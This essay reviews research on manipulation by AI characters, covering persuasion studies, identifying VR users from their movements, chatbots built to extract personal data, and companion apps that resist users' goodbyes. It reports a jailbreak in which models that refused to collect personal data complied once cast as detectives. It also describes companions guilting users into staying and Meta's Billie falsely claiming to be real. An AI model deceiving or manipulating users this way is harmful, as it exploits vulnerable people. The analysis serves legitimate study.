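Much larger studies have tested whether language models persuade better when they have information about their listener. In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg cites an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. The odds that someone would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.7% higher with GPT-4. If 30 out of 100 people would have moved towards a human opponent's view, about 44 would have moved towards GPT-4's. Wei and colleagues point out that this GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, which Rosenberg doesn't mention. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from that information and how much from GPT-4 itself.

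Results for written messages are mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Sandra Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's personalised messages about subjects such as exercise and charity had more influence than general ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than general ones in only one of its two studies, and appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. This suggests that the merchant with the cloak may do worse by guessing wrongly about the player than by not guessing.

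The largest of these experiments found only a small benefit from personal data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The models got personal information in several ways, including prompts that contained the person's initial opinion and reasons, and special training on data that included age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1.

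Other changes made much more difference:

| Change | Additional shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |

Prompts based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, sometimes did worse than simply telling the model to persuade. The most successful approach was to present many facts, or claims that sounded like facts. When asked to provide information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

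These results don't refute Rosenberg, because the loop depends on how the listener reacts from one turn to the next, not on personal data such as age and party, which stay the same throughout a conversation. Even the models without personal data could read each reply and respond to it. This ability may partly explain the advantage of conversation over a fixed message, though conversations also take longer and leave room for more facts.

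Hackenburg and colleagues also built something very close to the loop in text. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from the dialogue so far how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points for two freely available models, but by only about 0.63 for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. One of the free models had 8 billion parameters, four times as many as the model in PUBG Ally but still few enough to run on some home computers. With the reward model, it persuaded people about as well as one version of GPT-4o.

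This is the best evidence that choosing the next message by its predicted effect can work. It is less clear that the gain came from adapting to each person, because for the free models, the chosen replies also contained more factual claims, which tend to persuade people whoever they are.

Persuasion about politics may be a poor guide to persuasion in shopping, though. A merchant can offer few facts about a virtual cloak, so knowing that a player likes green or admires a particular champion might help it persuade more than it would in an argument about taxes. According to *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), earlier conversational characters with bodies that talked about the climate affected people's intentions and their preferences for sustainable products.

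### Copied movements and borrowed faces

A character with a body can adapt its movements and facial expressions as well as its words. *Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) describes the Stanford experiment, in which a virtual figure presented an argument to people wearing headsets. For some listeners, the figure copied their head movements after a four-second delay. For others, it replayed a previous participant's movements, a kind of comparison that Wei and colleagues' study lacks. Listeners found the copying figure more persuasive and generally didn't notice the copying. According to the British Psychological Society, there were 69 participants, and they knew that the figure was digital.

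Copying a person's movements can also make a program seem human. In *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008), pairs of people tried to tell each other from a computer agent in a very simple Turing test based on movement. When the agent copied them, they identified the other person less often than they would have by guessing.

In later experiments, the benefits of mimicry looked much less dependable. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) had people and life-sized virtual women on a projector screen take turns describing photographs. Some of the virtual women copied the person's head and upper-body movements. In the first study, the 50 participants reported slightly more rapport with the women who copied them, but not more trust.

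For the second study, Hale and Hamilton registered their method and analysis in advance so that they couldn't choose the most flattering result afterwards. Each of the 40 participants met four virtual women, and copying had no reliable effect on liking, rapport or trust. The same women also gave participants advice on finding their way through a virtual maze. Participants took the advice about 63% of the time, whether or not the woman giving it had copied them. Hale and Hamilton concluded that the small benefit in their first study might have been a false positive. They also describe work by Verberne and colleagues in which copying increased liking and trust for one virtual character but not for another.

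These results count against the idea that a character can win trust just by nodding when the player nods. They don't exactly repeat the 2005 experiment, since Hale and Hamilton's virtual women weren't arguing for anything. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* even reports negative social consequences when the imitator moves the same hand as the other person instead of mirroring them.

Some people notice when a character copies them. In Hale and Hamilton's first study, 11 of 36 people noticed when the copying was delayed by one second, compared with 1 of 26 when it was delayed by three seconds. In the second study, which used the longer delay, 8 of 48 noticed. The researchers excluded these people from the results, so the results don't show how people feel about a character after they notice it copying them.

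A subtler way to use a person's own features is to blend their face into the persuader's. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) digitally blended photographs of American politicians with those of more than 1,000 voters, so that each voter saw a candidate who looked slightly like them. Across three studies, this resemblance affected how voters judged the candidates. A Stanford University article reports that the resemblance swayed people who didn't know the candidates well or weren't firmly committed to a side, and that none of those swayed could tell the picture was a blend.

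The political effect is easy to exaggerate, because most voters in a well-known race already know whom they support. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* therefore treats the same experiments as evidence that appearance can do little. The effect also depends on the message. The National Communication Association describes a study of a speech about campus parking in which the benefit of a speaker with some of the listener's features depended on what the speech emphasised.

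This trick might work better in a game than in an election, because a player meeting an unknown merchant has no party loyalty to weaken its effect. But the operator would first need a picture of the player's real face, which someone playing Fortnite on a flat screen with a non-human avatar doesn't provide.

### Which premises hold

Platforms can sense some reactions, because a conversational character has to receive speech and most games record where players go and what they buy. Measuring heart rate and pupil size requires special hardware, and the readings are hard to interpret, but they can help identify the person wearing the headset even without revealing that person's emotions. Characters can also change their message in response to a player's reactions, as any language model does when it answers a question.

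Adapting to the user makes persuasion more effective only in some cases. Conversation persuades better than a fixed message, and choosing replies by their predicted effect can make a chatbot more persuasive. Using a profile of the user adds little to political persuasion and has mixed effects elsewhere. Wei and colleagues' study of bodily signals justifies a larger one with a better comparison, but it is not enough to support Rosenberg's prediction of unprecedented manipulation.

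Players may well miss the adaptation, at least while each is alone with the character. Participants in Wei and colleagues' study found it hard to spot even after the experimenter had told them about it. ODNI expected players to expose manipulation together, but that expectation concerned rules that were the same for everyone. When a character tells each player something different, there is no single trick for the community to discover. But two friends who compare what the merchant told them may find that he praised the cloak as a rare treasure to one and as a sensible bargain to the other.

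A slower feedback loop would avoid most of the technical difficulties. A creator can change the merchant's persona prompt, check whether more visitors buy the cloak, keep the version that sells best and repeat. This adapts the merchant to players in general rather than to each individual, much as Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from thousands of past conversations. Sales records directly measure what the creator wants to know, and Fortnite creators can already see how well they convert visitors into buyers.

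## Learning about players from what they say and do

Facts about a player can help a merchant character sell to them or a fraudster imitate their friend more convincingly. Software can recognise a returning user, even one who has come back under a new name. It can also infer attributes the player never mentioned, such as age or poor eyesight, or ask the player directly. Refusing to answer questions doesn't prevent the first two methods, because a player's voice or way of moving may still reveal a good deal.

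In the early 1990s, Julia kept notes on the players it met. American intelligence agencies later funded a much larger attempt to learn about people from their avatars.

### The Reynard programme

In April 2009 IARPA, the research-funding office of the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a programme called Reynard. Its premise, according to IARPA's official summary, *Reynard*, was that people's real-world characteristics show in their behaviour in virtual worlds. IARPA wanted to find signs of players' gender, approximate age, economic status, education, occupation, ideology, influence over others, location, native language and culture. Five teams studied more than 15,000 players from nine countries, according to programme manager Rita Bush's preface to *Predicting Real World Behaviors from Virtual World Data* (Ahmad, Shen and colleagues, 2014). Bush accepts that players can pretend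 to be someone else, but argues that few can keep it up while also fighting a dragon.

The contractor SAIC asked 114 adults to record an hour of their usual play in Guild Wars or Aion, two online role-playing games. Trained observers noted what each avatar looked like and did, and a statistical method searched for the features that best separated groups of players. The method correctly identified gender in 83% of cases, age group in 70%, level of extraversion in 68%, education in 66% and submissiveness to authority in 65%. Since 62% of the players were men, guessing "male" every time would have been right in 62% of cases.

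SAIC published one equation for men and one for women, and the higher result decides the guess. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a single score:

score = 4.222 × male avatar + 4.229 × support role + 2.348 × covered hair − 1.925

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, and a positive score means "male". Any one of the three features is enough to make the score positive, so the model classifies the player as a man unless the avatar is female, spends less than half its fighting time healing or helping others, and shows its hair. It therefore misclassifies any woman whose avatar wears a helmet that hides its hair. Healing counts towards "male" because men who play female characters often make them healers, according to earlier research that SAIC cites. SAIC's team could only guess that these men also care less about showing their avatar's hair.

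*Fusing Quantitative and Qualitative Methods in Virtual Worlds Behavioral Research* (Symborski, Jackson and colleagues, 2013) had reported a similar accuracy, 84%, in predicting gender among a smaller group of 80 players. Only three women in that group played male avatars, so much of the accuracy came from the avatar's gender.

SAIC's observers learned nothing useful from chat, because many players typed nothing and the rest mostly discussed the game. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, had more success with language. Of the players whose avatar name was all in capitals and who left out words like "the", 92% were in the youngest age group. But this rule found only 12% of the youngest players, so someone could use it to find a few children, but an operator could not use it to check everyone's age.

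SRI also looked at whether names could link one person's avatars across different worlds. Lawson and Taylor (2011), in *The Names People Play*, found that two names chosen by the same player shared an average of 3.2 pairs of neighbouring letters, compared with 0.59 for names chosen by different players. But more than half of the same-player name pairs shared none, so comparing names this way would often fail to link a player's avatars.

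Results from one game may not carry over to another. Ahmad and colleagues describe a model of how teams form that fitted both World of Warcraft guilds and Los Angeles street gangs. When they tried it on guilds in EverQuest II, the results were almost the opposite. One of Reynard's difficulties was that SAIC's players had little reason to chat. A conversational character could remove that difficulty by asking players questions.

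### Spies in World of Warcraft

Reynard's volunteers in the SAIC study signed consent forms, but the American National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ collected data about other players without their consent, according to documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. One of these, *MHS and GCHQ "Get in the Game" with Target Development*, describes how staff at Menwith Hill, a base in Yorkshire, extracted World of Warcraft data from intercepted communications, including countries, time zones and network addresses. GCHQ then matched people it was already watching to login times.

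GCHQ gathered three days of Second Life chat, instant messages and financial transactions, totaling 176,677 lines, while testing whether it could spy on the virtual world in real time. ProPublica, which reported on documents about the surveillance with the New York Times and the Guardian, found no counterterrorism successes in them. GCHQ did help the London police against a gang selling stolen credit card details. World of Warcraft's maker said it had not given permission for any surveillance and didn't know of any.

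The agencies needed people to question players. An informer with an avatar helped in the credit card case, and so many American agents were active in Second Life that an NSA document proposed a group to keep them from interfering with each other. A language model could question thousands of players at once, which makes questioning cost much less than it did in 2008.

### Recognising people by their movements

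A headset and two hand controllers each report their position and orientation as six numbers, usually between 60 and 144 times a second. A multiplayer game has to send much of this data to other players' machines so that they can draw the avatar. The operator, and to some extent any other player, therefore receives a recording of how someone moves.

*Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. The players had uploaded the recordings to a public leaderboard. Louis Rosenberg, who proposed the persuasion loop, was one of the researchers. For each sliced block, software summarised the player's movement in the second before the cut and the second after it, using figures such as the highest, lowest and average position of each hand. It added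 details of the block so that it could compare people doing the same thing. The researchers trained a set of decision-tree models on five minutes of movement per person, then tested them on recordings from other sessions, almost always from a different day.

| Movement used for the test | Players correctly identified |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 1 minute | 92.78% |
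| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

Random guessing would be right about once in 55,000 attempts. Experienced players were the easiest to recognise, with over 99.5% accuracy for those with 100 or more recordings, probably because practice had made their movements more consistent.

The arithmetic of identification helps to explain how this is possible. One bit of information is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits a group in half, so the number of bits needed to single out one person among N is:

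bits = log₂ N

Identifying one player among 55,541 takes 15.8 bits of information. Nair and colleagues estimate that the eight most useful features, which mainly reflect height and arm length, provide about 12 bits. Since 2¹² is 4,096, body measurements alone would narrow 55,541 people to about 14. The way a person moves has to supply the remaining 3.8 bits. Identifying one of Roblox's 80 million daily users would take 26.3 bits, and the same 12 bits would leave about 19,500 candidates.

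Everyone in the study was slicing blocks, an unusually repetitive action, and Nair and colleagues say the method might not work as well elsewhere. The right player was also always among the candidates, so the test doesn't show how often the software would misidentify a newcomer as a known player. The leaderboard had existed for less than a year, so it's unclear whether an operator could recognise a player after five years, a knee injury or a growth spurt. The method also needs head and hand recordings, which someone playing Fortnite on a flat screen doesn't produce.

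Researchers have since worked on some of these gaps. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026), a benchmark of newer methods, cites 2025 work by Latoschik and others on recognising people across applications. *SoK* (2026), a review of movement data and privacy, lists a 2025 paper on identifying people by the gestures they make in conversation. If this method works well, a character could collect the gestures needed to identify someone just by keeping them talking.

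### Puzzles that take measurements

Passive recording can miss information about players because they may never do the thing that would reveal it. For example, few players stand with both arms stretched out, so a headset rarely gets a clean measurement of their arm span. A game can get that measurement by giving players a reason to stretch out their arms.

For *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*, Nair, Garrido and colleagues (2022) built a VR escape room set in an office building, where 50 people solved puzzles to open a series of doors. Many of the puzzles were also tests. One contained a password that people with red-green colour blindness couldn't read. Another made players crouch, which gave a rough measure of fitness. Others were disguised parts of a screening test for dementia. After 10 to 20 minutes, the researchers had estimated more than 25 attributes of each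 player.

| Attribute | How the game obtained it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Position of the headset | Within 5 cm for 76% |
| Arm span | A puzzle requiring a certain pose | Within 7 cm for 78% |
| Low fitness | Depth of a squat | 86% |
| Red-green colour blindness | A password in confusing colours | 100% |
| Short-sightedness | Reading tasks | 80% |
| Reaction time above or below 250 milliseconds | Response to a visual signal | 88% |
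| A second language | Where multilingual players looked | 90% |
| Location | Delay in reaching several servers | Within 500 km for 94% |

Some of the other scores are less impressive than they look. The game identified the dominant hand in 96% of cases, but 94% of the players were right-handed, so guessing right-handed every time would have been nearly as accurate. It detected every disability the players had reported, but there were only four. College students were also overrepresented among the players.

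The number of attributes collected is a poor guide to how easily someone can be identified. Nair and colleagues point out that they collected more than the 15 attributes that, by an earlier estimate, would identify every American. But in this group, handedness provides only about a third of a bit of information on average, and arm span adds little once height is known.

The players knew that the game was collecting personal data, but not which kinds. When the researchers asked afterwards, nobody could name more than three of the attributes. The study didn't test a version of the game without the puzzles, so it doesn't measure how much they added to what the game could learn about players. It's fairly clear that they helped with some attributes, because a player can spend years in a virtual world without showing whether they can tell red from green.

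None of the puzzles involved a conversational character. Players spoke passwords aloud, and the researchers listened and pressed a key. Speech recognition could now replace the researchers, and a guard character could test a visitor's eyesight by asking them to read the sign above the gate, which would fit the story.

### How weak cues add up

Cues can reveal much more together than alone. In the escape room, a model that used only the player's voice identified ethnicity correctly 66% of the time. Adding language and height raised the accuracy to 98%.

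Bayes' rule updates the odds that something is true by multiplying them by how many times more common each new cue is when that thing is true than when it is false. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a player is under 18. If 20% of its players are, the odds start at 20/80, or 0.25. The figures below are invented.

| Cue | How many times more common among under-18s | Odds so far | Probability |
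|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Avatar's name is all in capitals | 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Usually arrives just after school ends | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Mentions homework | 3 | 3.00 | 75% |

No single cue would raise the probability that the player is a child above 43%, but together they raise it to 75%. This calculation assumes that the cues are independent among adults and among children. They are probably related, because a teacher, like a child, comes home when school ends and talks about homework, so the true probability is lower than 75%.

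A system that only records players has to wait until a player says or does something that shows whether they are a teacher or a pupil. A conversational character can ask, "Did you have to mark it or hand it in?" It can also ask when the question will sound like friendly interest, perhaps after a shared victory. The character's main advantage over a recording is that it can pick the most informative question.

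### Chatbots instructed to ask

Players might refuse to answer, or lie. To find out how often people do either, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) had 502 people each chat in text with one of 12 chatbots for *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. The chatbots were made by pairing each of three language models with four sets of instructions. Participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and learned its real purpose at the end.

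| Type of chatbot | Instructions | Personal information obtained | Signs of discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chat with the user | Almost none | Few |
| Direct | Ask for personal information at every turn | Most, about equal with the helpful type | In 33.6% of conversations |
| Helpful | Answer the request first, then ask | Most, about equal with the direct type | In 19% of conversations |
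| Sympathetic | Also offer support, tell stories about others and promise confidentiality | Less, but significantly more than the ordinary type | None reported |

People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often gave details of their health or income. More than 90% of those who talked to one of the three types of prying chatbot disclosed some personal details. In a separate comparison, only 24% of people gave any such details on a form that offered a more personal chat in return.

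The direct and helpful chatbots gathered the most information, but much of it may have been false. One participant felt "like I was being interrogated", and another told the chatbot to call him Knight. The researchers checked some answers against the recruitment company's records and confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or helpful chatbot, four to a sympathetic one and three to an ordinary one. Participants rated the sympathetic chatbots as no less trustworthy than the ordinary ones.

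Zhan and colleagues call sympathy the clear winner, and it is for an attacker who wants honest answers without raising suspicion. But it may not have produced the largest number of true facts, because the software that counted disclosures also counted false ones. A spammer who wants as many names as possible might still prefer to ask directly.

The chatbots were easy to make. All three models refused when the researchers told them to collect personal information, but complied when given the role of an investigator or detective who was building a profile. This is worrying for games, where prompting a character to be a nosy detective is normal. A creator could also define a structured output that records the player's answer, much as the guard's output opens the gate. Whether the creator could then take that answer out of the game would depend on the operator's rules and tools.

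These results come from text chats with paid participants, many of whom wanted help with a real problem such as changing jobs. The virtual interviewer in Lucas and colleagues' clinic study had a body and got people to talk about themselves, but its purpose was not hidden. A game character that secretly collects facts would combine the two situations, and we can only guess how well that would work. A voice and a face might make its sympathy more convincing. But players may answer in character, with invented details that would make a profile of them less useful.

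### Masking, and what it leaves exposed

Players can protect themselves from questions by lying, as Knight did, but they can't easily fake the body measurements their headsets send out. A system called MetaGuard, which Nair and colleagues describe as reasonably effective, does this for them by adding random errors to the measurements. It might present a player who is 170 cm tall as 176 cm in one session and 168 cm in the next. The error has to stay the same throughout a session, because an observer could average out one that changed from moment to moment. Larger errors give more privacy but make the player's virtual hands less accurate.

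False measurements hide only part of what identifies a person. In the Beat Saber study, fixed features such as height supplied 22.9% of what the model learned, while movement supplied 73.9%. *SoK* lists a 2024 project on "deep motion masking", which tries to anonymise movement in real time, and work on the effect of degrading the data. Masking also has to leave the game playable, which people can judge only by wearing the headset. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026) addresses this problem. Nair and colleagues suggest using special hardware for competitive games, where any change to a player's movements could alter the score. The hardware would let players check what software the server is running before they send it any data.

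Masking doesn't prevent puzzles or questions from revealing information about a player. However well the software disguises a player's hands, the game can still record that he couldn't read the red password. To deal with questions, Zhan and colleagues propose warnings about what a chatbot is collecting, and software that detects personal details before the user sends them. They did not test either idea.

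An operator's promise not to store recordings helps, but less than players may assume. Epic says that it does not keep the audio of conversations with Fortnite characters, so a thief who breaks in later will find no voices to copy. However, the promise does not cover information that software derives from the audio. Software could estimate a speaker's age within seconds, save the words "probably under 13" and delete the sound. There is no sign that Epic does this, and a company might have a good reason to, such as protecting children. Useful information about a player can take up very little space, as in the profile that KRAFTON's Ally keeps of each player.

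## Characters that sell and keep users attached

The company that runs a character can misuse a player's profile without anyone stealing it. The company may earn more when the player stays longer or buys something, and it can use whatever the character has stored about the player to encourage either. A creator with a shop on a Fortnite island has a similar incentive but less data.

Attachment is an emotional bond that makes someone want to be near a particular person or thing and feel distress at losing it. Players have long felt it for characters whose lines were all scripted, so it isn't a sign of wrongdoing. A retention tactic is a feature meant to stop users from leaving or to bring them back. Selling by a trusted character means using the affection or authority a character has in a story to get people to spend real money.

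Good writing also keeps people up late. One way to tell it from a retention tactic is to look at what triggers the character's behaviour. A squire who weeps before a battle because the story has reached that point is ordinary drama. If he weeps because the player has opened the exit menu or let a subscription lapse, his behaviour is tied to the company's revenue. A cliffhanger is a borderline case, since writers use it to bring audiences back, but it comes at the end of an episode, when the audience is free to stop.

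### Strawberry Shortcake's knife

Familiar characters were used to sell things to preschoolers before language models could write dialogue for them. *Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (Meyer, Adkins and colleagues, 2019) examined 135 apps for children aged five and under, 39 found by tracking which apps families used and 96 taken from the most downloaded in Google's app store. Characters from toy and cartoon franchises appeared in 65 of the apps, and 40 offered purchases during play.

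In Barbie Magical Fashion, Barbie narrates the game and encourages children to use dresses and shoes that cost money. In Strawberry Shortcake Bake Shop, Strawberry Shortcake tells the player how much better the locked tools are than the free ones. A researcher bought the locked tools and found that they were better. The free wooden knife took many strokes to cut a cake, while the paid metal one took a single swipe. After a few levels, the player can't fill orders without paying, and Strawberry Shortcake remarks on the failure. In other apps, characters look disappointed when a child doesn't choose a locked item.

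What Strawberry Shortcake said about the knife was true, but only because the app's makers had made the free knife so bad. The pressure to buy came from a character the child loved and a task the child couldn't finish.

Meyer and colleagues did not count how many characters urged purchases or measure how children reacted, so their study describes what the apps contained but not how much they sold. The campaign group Fairplay and other advocates used the findings to ask the US Federal Trade Commission to act against the makers of such apps. *Design tricks commonly used to monetize young children's app use*, by Mostafavi, describes a later study that found that children whose parents had less education were more likely to use apps with manipulative features.

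### The television rule against host-selling

American regulators had faced the same problem on television. In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, told them it expected "host-selling" to end. The FCC's *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000) defines this as using a programme's characters or hosts to sell products in commercials during or next to their own show. Congress endorsed the policy in 1990.

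The FCC argued that children trust sales pitches more than adults do and can't tell programmes from advertising. It therefore requires children's programmes to separate the show from the commercials by at least five seconds, with a message such as "and now a word from our sponsor", and bars the show's characters from appearing in those commercials. Broadcasters later accepted a similar arrangement for websites they advertised during children's shows, which required a buffer between the character and the sales pitch, according to Next TV's *FCC OK's Kids TV Compromise*.

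The rule covers television, so it doesn't apply to a merchant in Fortnite, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a character that converses. A cartoon host says the same thing to every child, while a conversational character can use the child's name, mention last week's lost tournament and answer objections. It can also move from the story to a sales pitch and back within a sentence. Research cited by Meyer and colleagues suggests that children under about six to eight can't distinguish advertising from the content around it. The argument is weaker for a twelve-year-old, who probably recognizes a sales pitch but may still find it hard to refuse a character he likes.

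The FCC's remedy is harder to apply to conversations with characters. Advertisements in apps are already less distinct than those on television, and BBB National Programs, a US self-regulatory body, warns that some look like part of the game, such as a treasure chest. A conversation has no commercial breaks. An operator could separate sales from conversation by forbidding characters to discuss anything that costs real money and selling only through a shop screen with no characters on it. But a character with no access to the shop could still tell a child that champions don't wear plain cloaks, and a filter that checks for prices wouldn't catch that.

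### How companions answer a goodbye

Companion apps can profit from adults even if their characters don't recommend anything. Most sell subscriptions, add-ons or advertising space, which tend to bring in more money when people talk for longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to stop talking.

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. Researchers found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing companion. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half. A goodbye therefore signals to the software that the user is about to leave.

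To see how companions respond, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges of messages, the user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of them independently checked every reply for emotional manipulation. They used six categories:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting that the user will miss something
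- claiming that the departure hurts the companion
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint

The two coders agreed on nearly every reply. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, but in none from Flourish. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

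These figures don't show who was responsible for the clingy replies. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-made characters. A clingy reply might come from the operator's training, a creator's persona prompt or a model imitating the clingy lovers in its training text. However, Flourish's result shows that a companion doesn't have to give such replies.

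De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same five lines or a neutral reply, then rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to quit such an app.

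| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
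| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five lines kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages. The time people stayed rose at most about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half.

Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The promise of "one more thing" kept people chatting by making them curious, while anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. The researchers found no effect of guilt, perhaps because people don't feel they owe much to someone they met 15 minutes ago. Among people who wrote back after a manipulative line, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. One answered Jessie's pleading with "You take care of yourself too".

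The "one more thing" line held people longest and caused the least resentment. People rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it made them no more inclined to quit, whereas begging and grabbing made them much more inclined to. A company guided by customer complaints would probably drop the grabbing and keep the line that holds people longest.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. But the experimenters decided when people said goodbye, so nobody had a pressing reason to leave, and many people would also wait if a human said there was one more thing. The experiments also don't show whether such lines increase the hours people spend on an app over a month. All of the evidence comes from text, in which Jessie's grab was a phrase between asterisks. An animated companion in a virtual world could step into the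 doorway, and the experiments didn't test how people would react to that.

### Longer relationships and animated bodies

Guilt may affect users more after months with the same companion. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.

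The most alarming case involved a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. It became possessive and threatened to kill itself when the participant tried to break up with it. The threat frightened the participant, though it may have suited the character.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to build and look after relationships. They recruited participants through online forums and by approaching people who had written publicly about their companions, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

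A moving body may make a companion harder to give up. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to leave the app Kindroid but kept going back because its companions could wave and their mouths moved when they talked. Replika shows its companion as an animated figure in a room the user can decorate. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested Replika and four other popular companion apps in November 2025. They found that the figure appeared in the background of Replika's subscription screens and expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it, much as characters in the apps Meyer and colleagues studied looked disappointed when a child didn't buy something.

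Three of the five apps, including Replika, gave the relationship a level that users could raise, and all five had their own currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. When a researcher wrote that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go!" The researchers sent this message only once to each app, so they can't say how typical the answer is. They also disagreed about whether it is manipulative for a character to thank a user for a purchase. Thanking someone for a present is good manners, and a writer might well include it, but users pay the company for these presents.

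Animated companions are spreading. xAI added 3D characters to its Grok app in July 2025, according to *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026). The paper notes that studies of people's relationships with AI have not isolated the effect of a body, and it proposes a tool that changes the body while keeping the AI the same. *If I Can See You* (2026) cites evidence that gaze, gesture and voice can affect trust and what people disclose, but finds that less is known about people who already have a close AI companion. A body plausibly makes a companion harder to leave, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

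### Big sis Billie

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman in New York who was actually Big sis Billie, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. He had had a stroke years earlier and was waiting for a dementia screening. He fell while hurrying to the train and died after three days on life support. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with his family.

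Users create most of the characters on Meta's platforms, but Meta created Billie itself, as a supportive older sister. The chatbot flirted with Wongbandue, although he never asked for romance. When he asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address and a door code.

He was asking a sincere question about the world, so nobody can excuse the answer as part of a game. Meta had labelled the chatbot, but not very effectively. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the name, while the picture had a blue tick next to it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

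Meta's internal rules for chatbots ran to more than 200 pages but did not restrict the bots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings. Current and former employees said the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Horwitz does not report that anyone at Meta instructed Billie to invite users to an apartment.

After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children. It left the passages allowing it with adults unchanged and declined to comment on Wongbandue's death. Four months after he died, Billie was still suggesting dates and invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

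Clearer labels might have helped Wongbandue, but users can know that a character isn't real and still be deeply attached to it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he still felt that she existed. The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had caused his suicide. The company declined to discuss the suit but told Reuters that it prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people. Recognising a manipulative tactic may not protect users either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who identified manipulative designs still reported being influenced by them.

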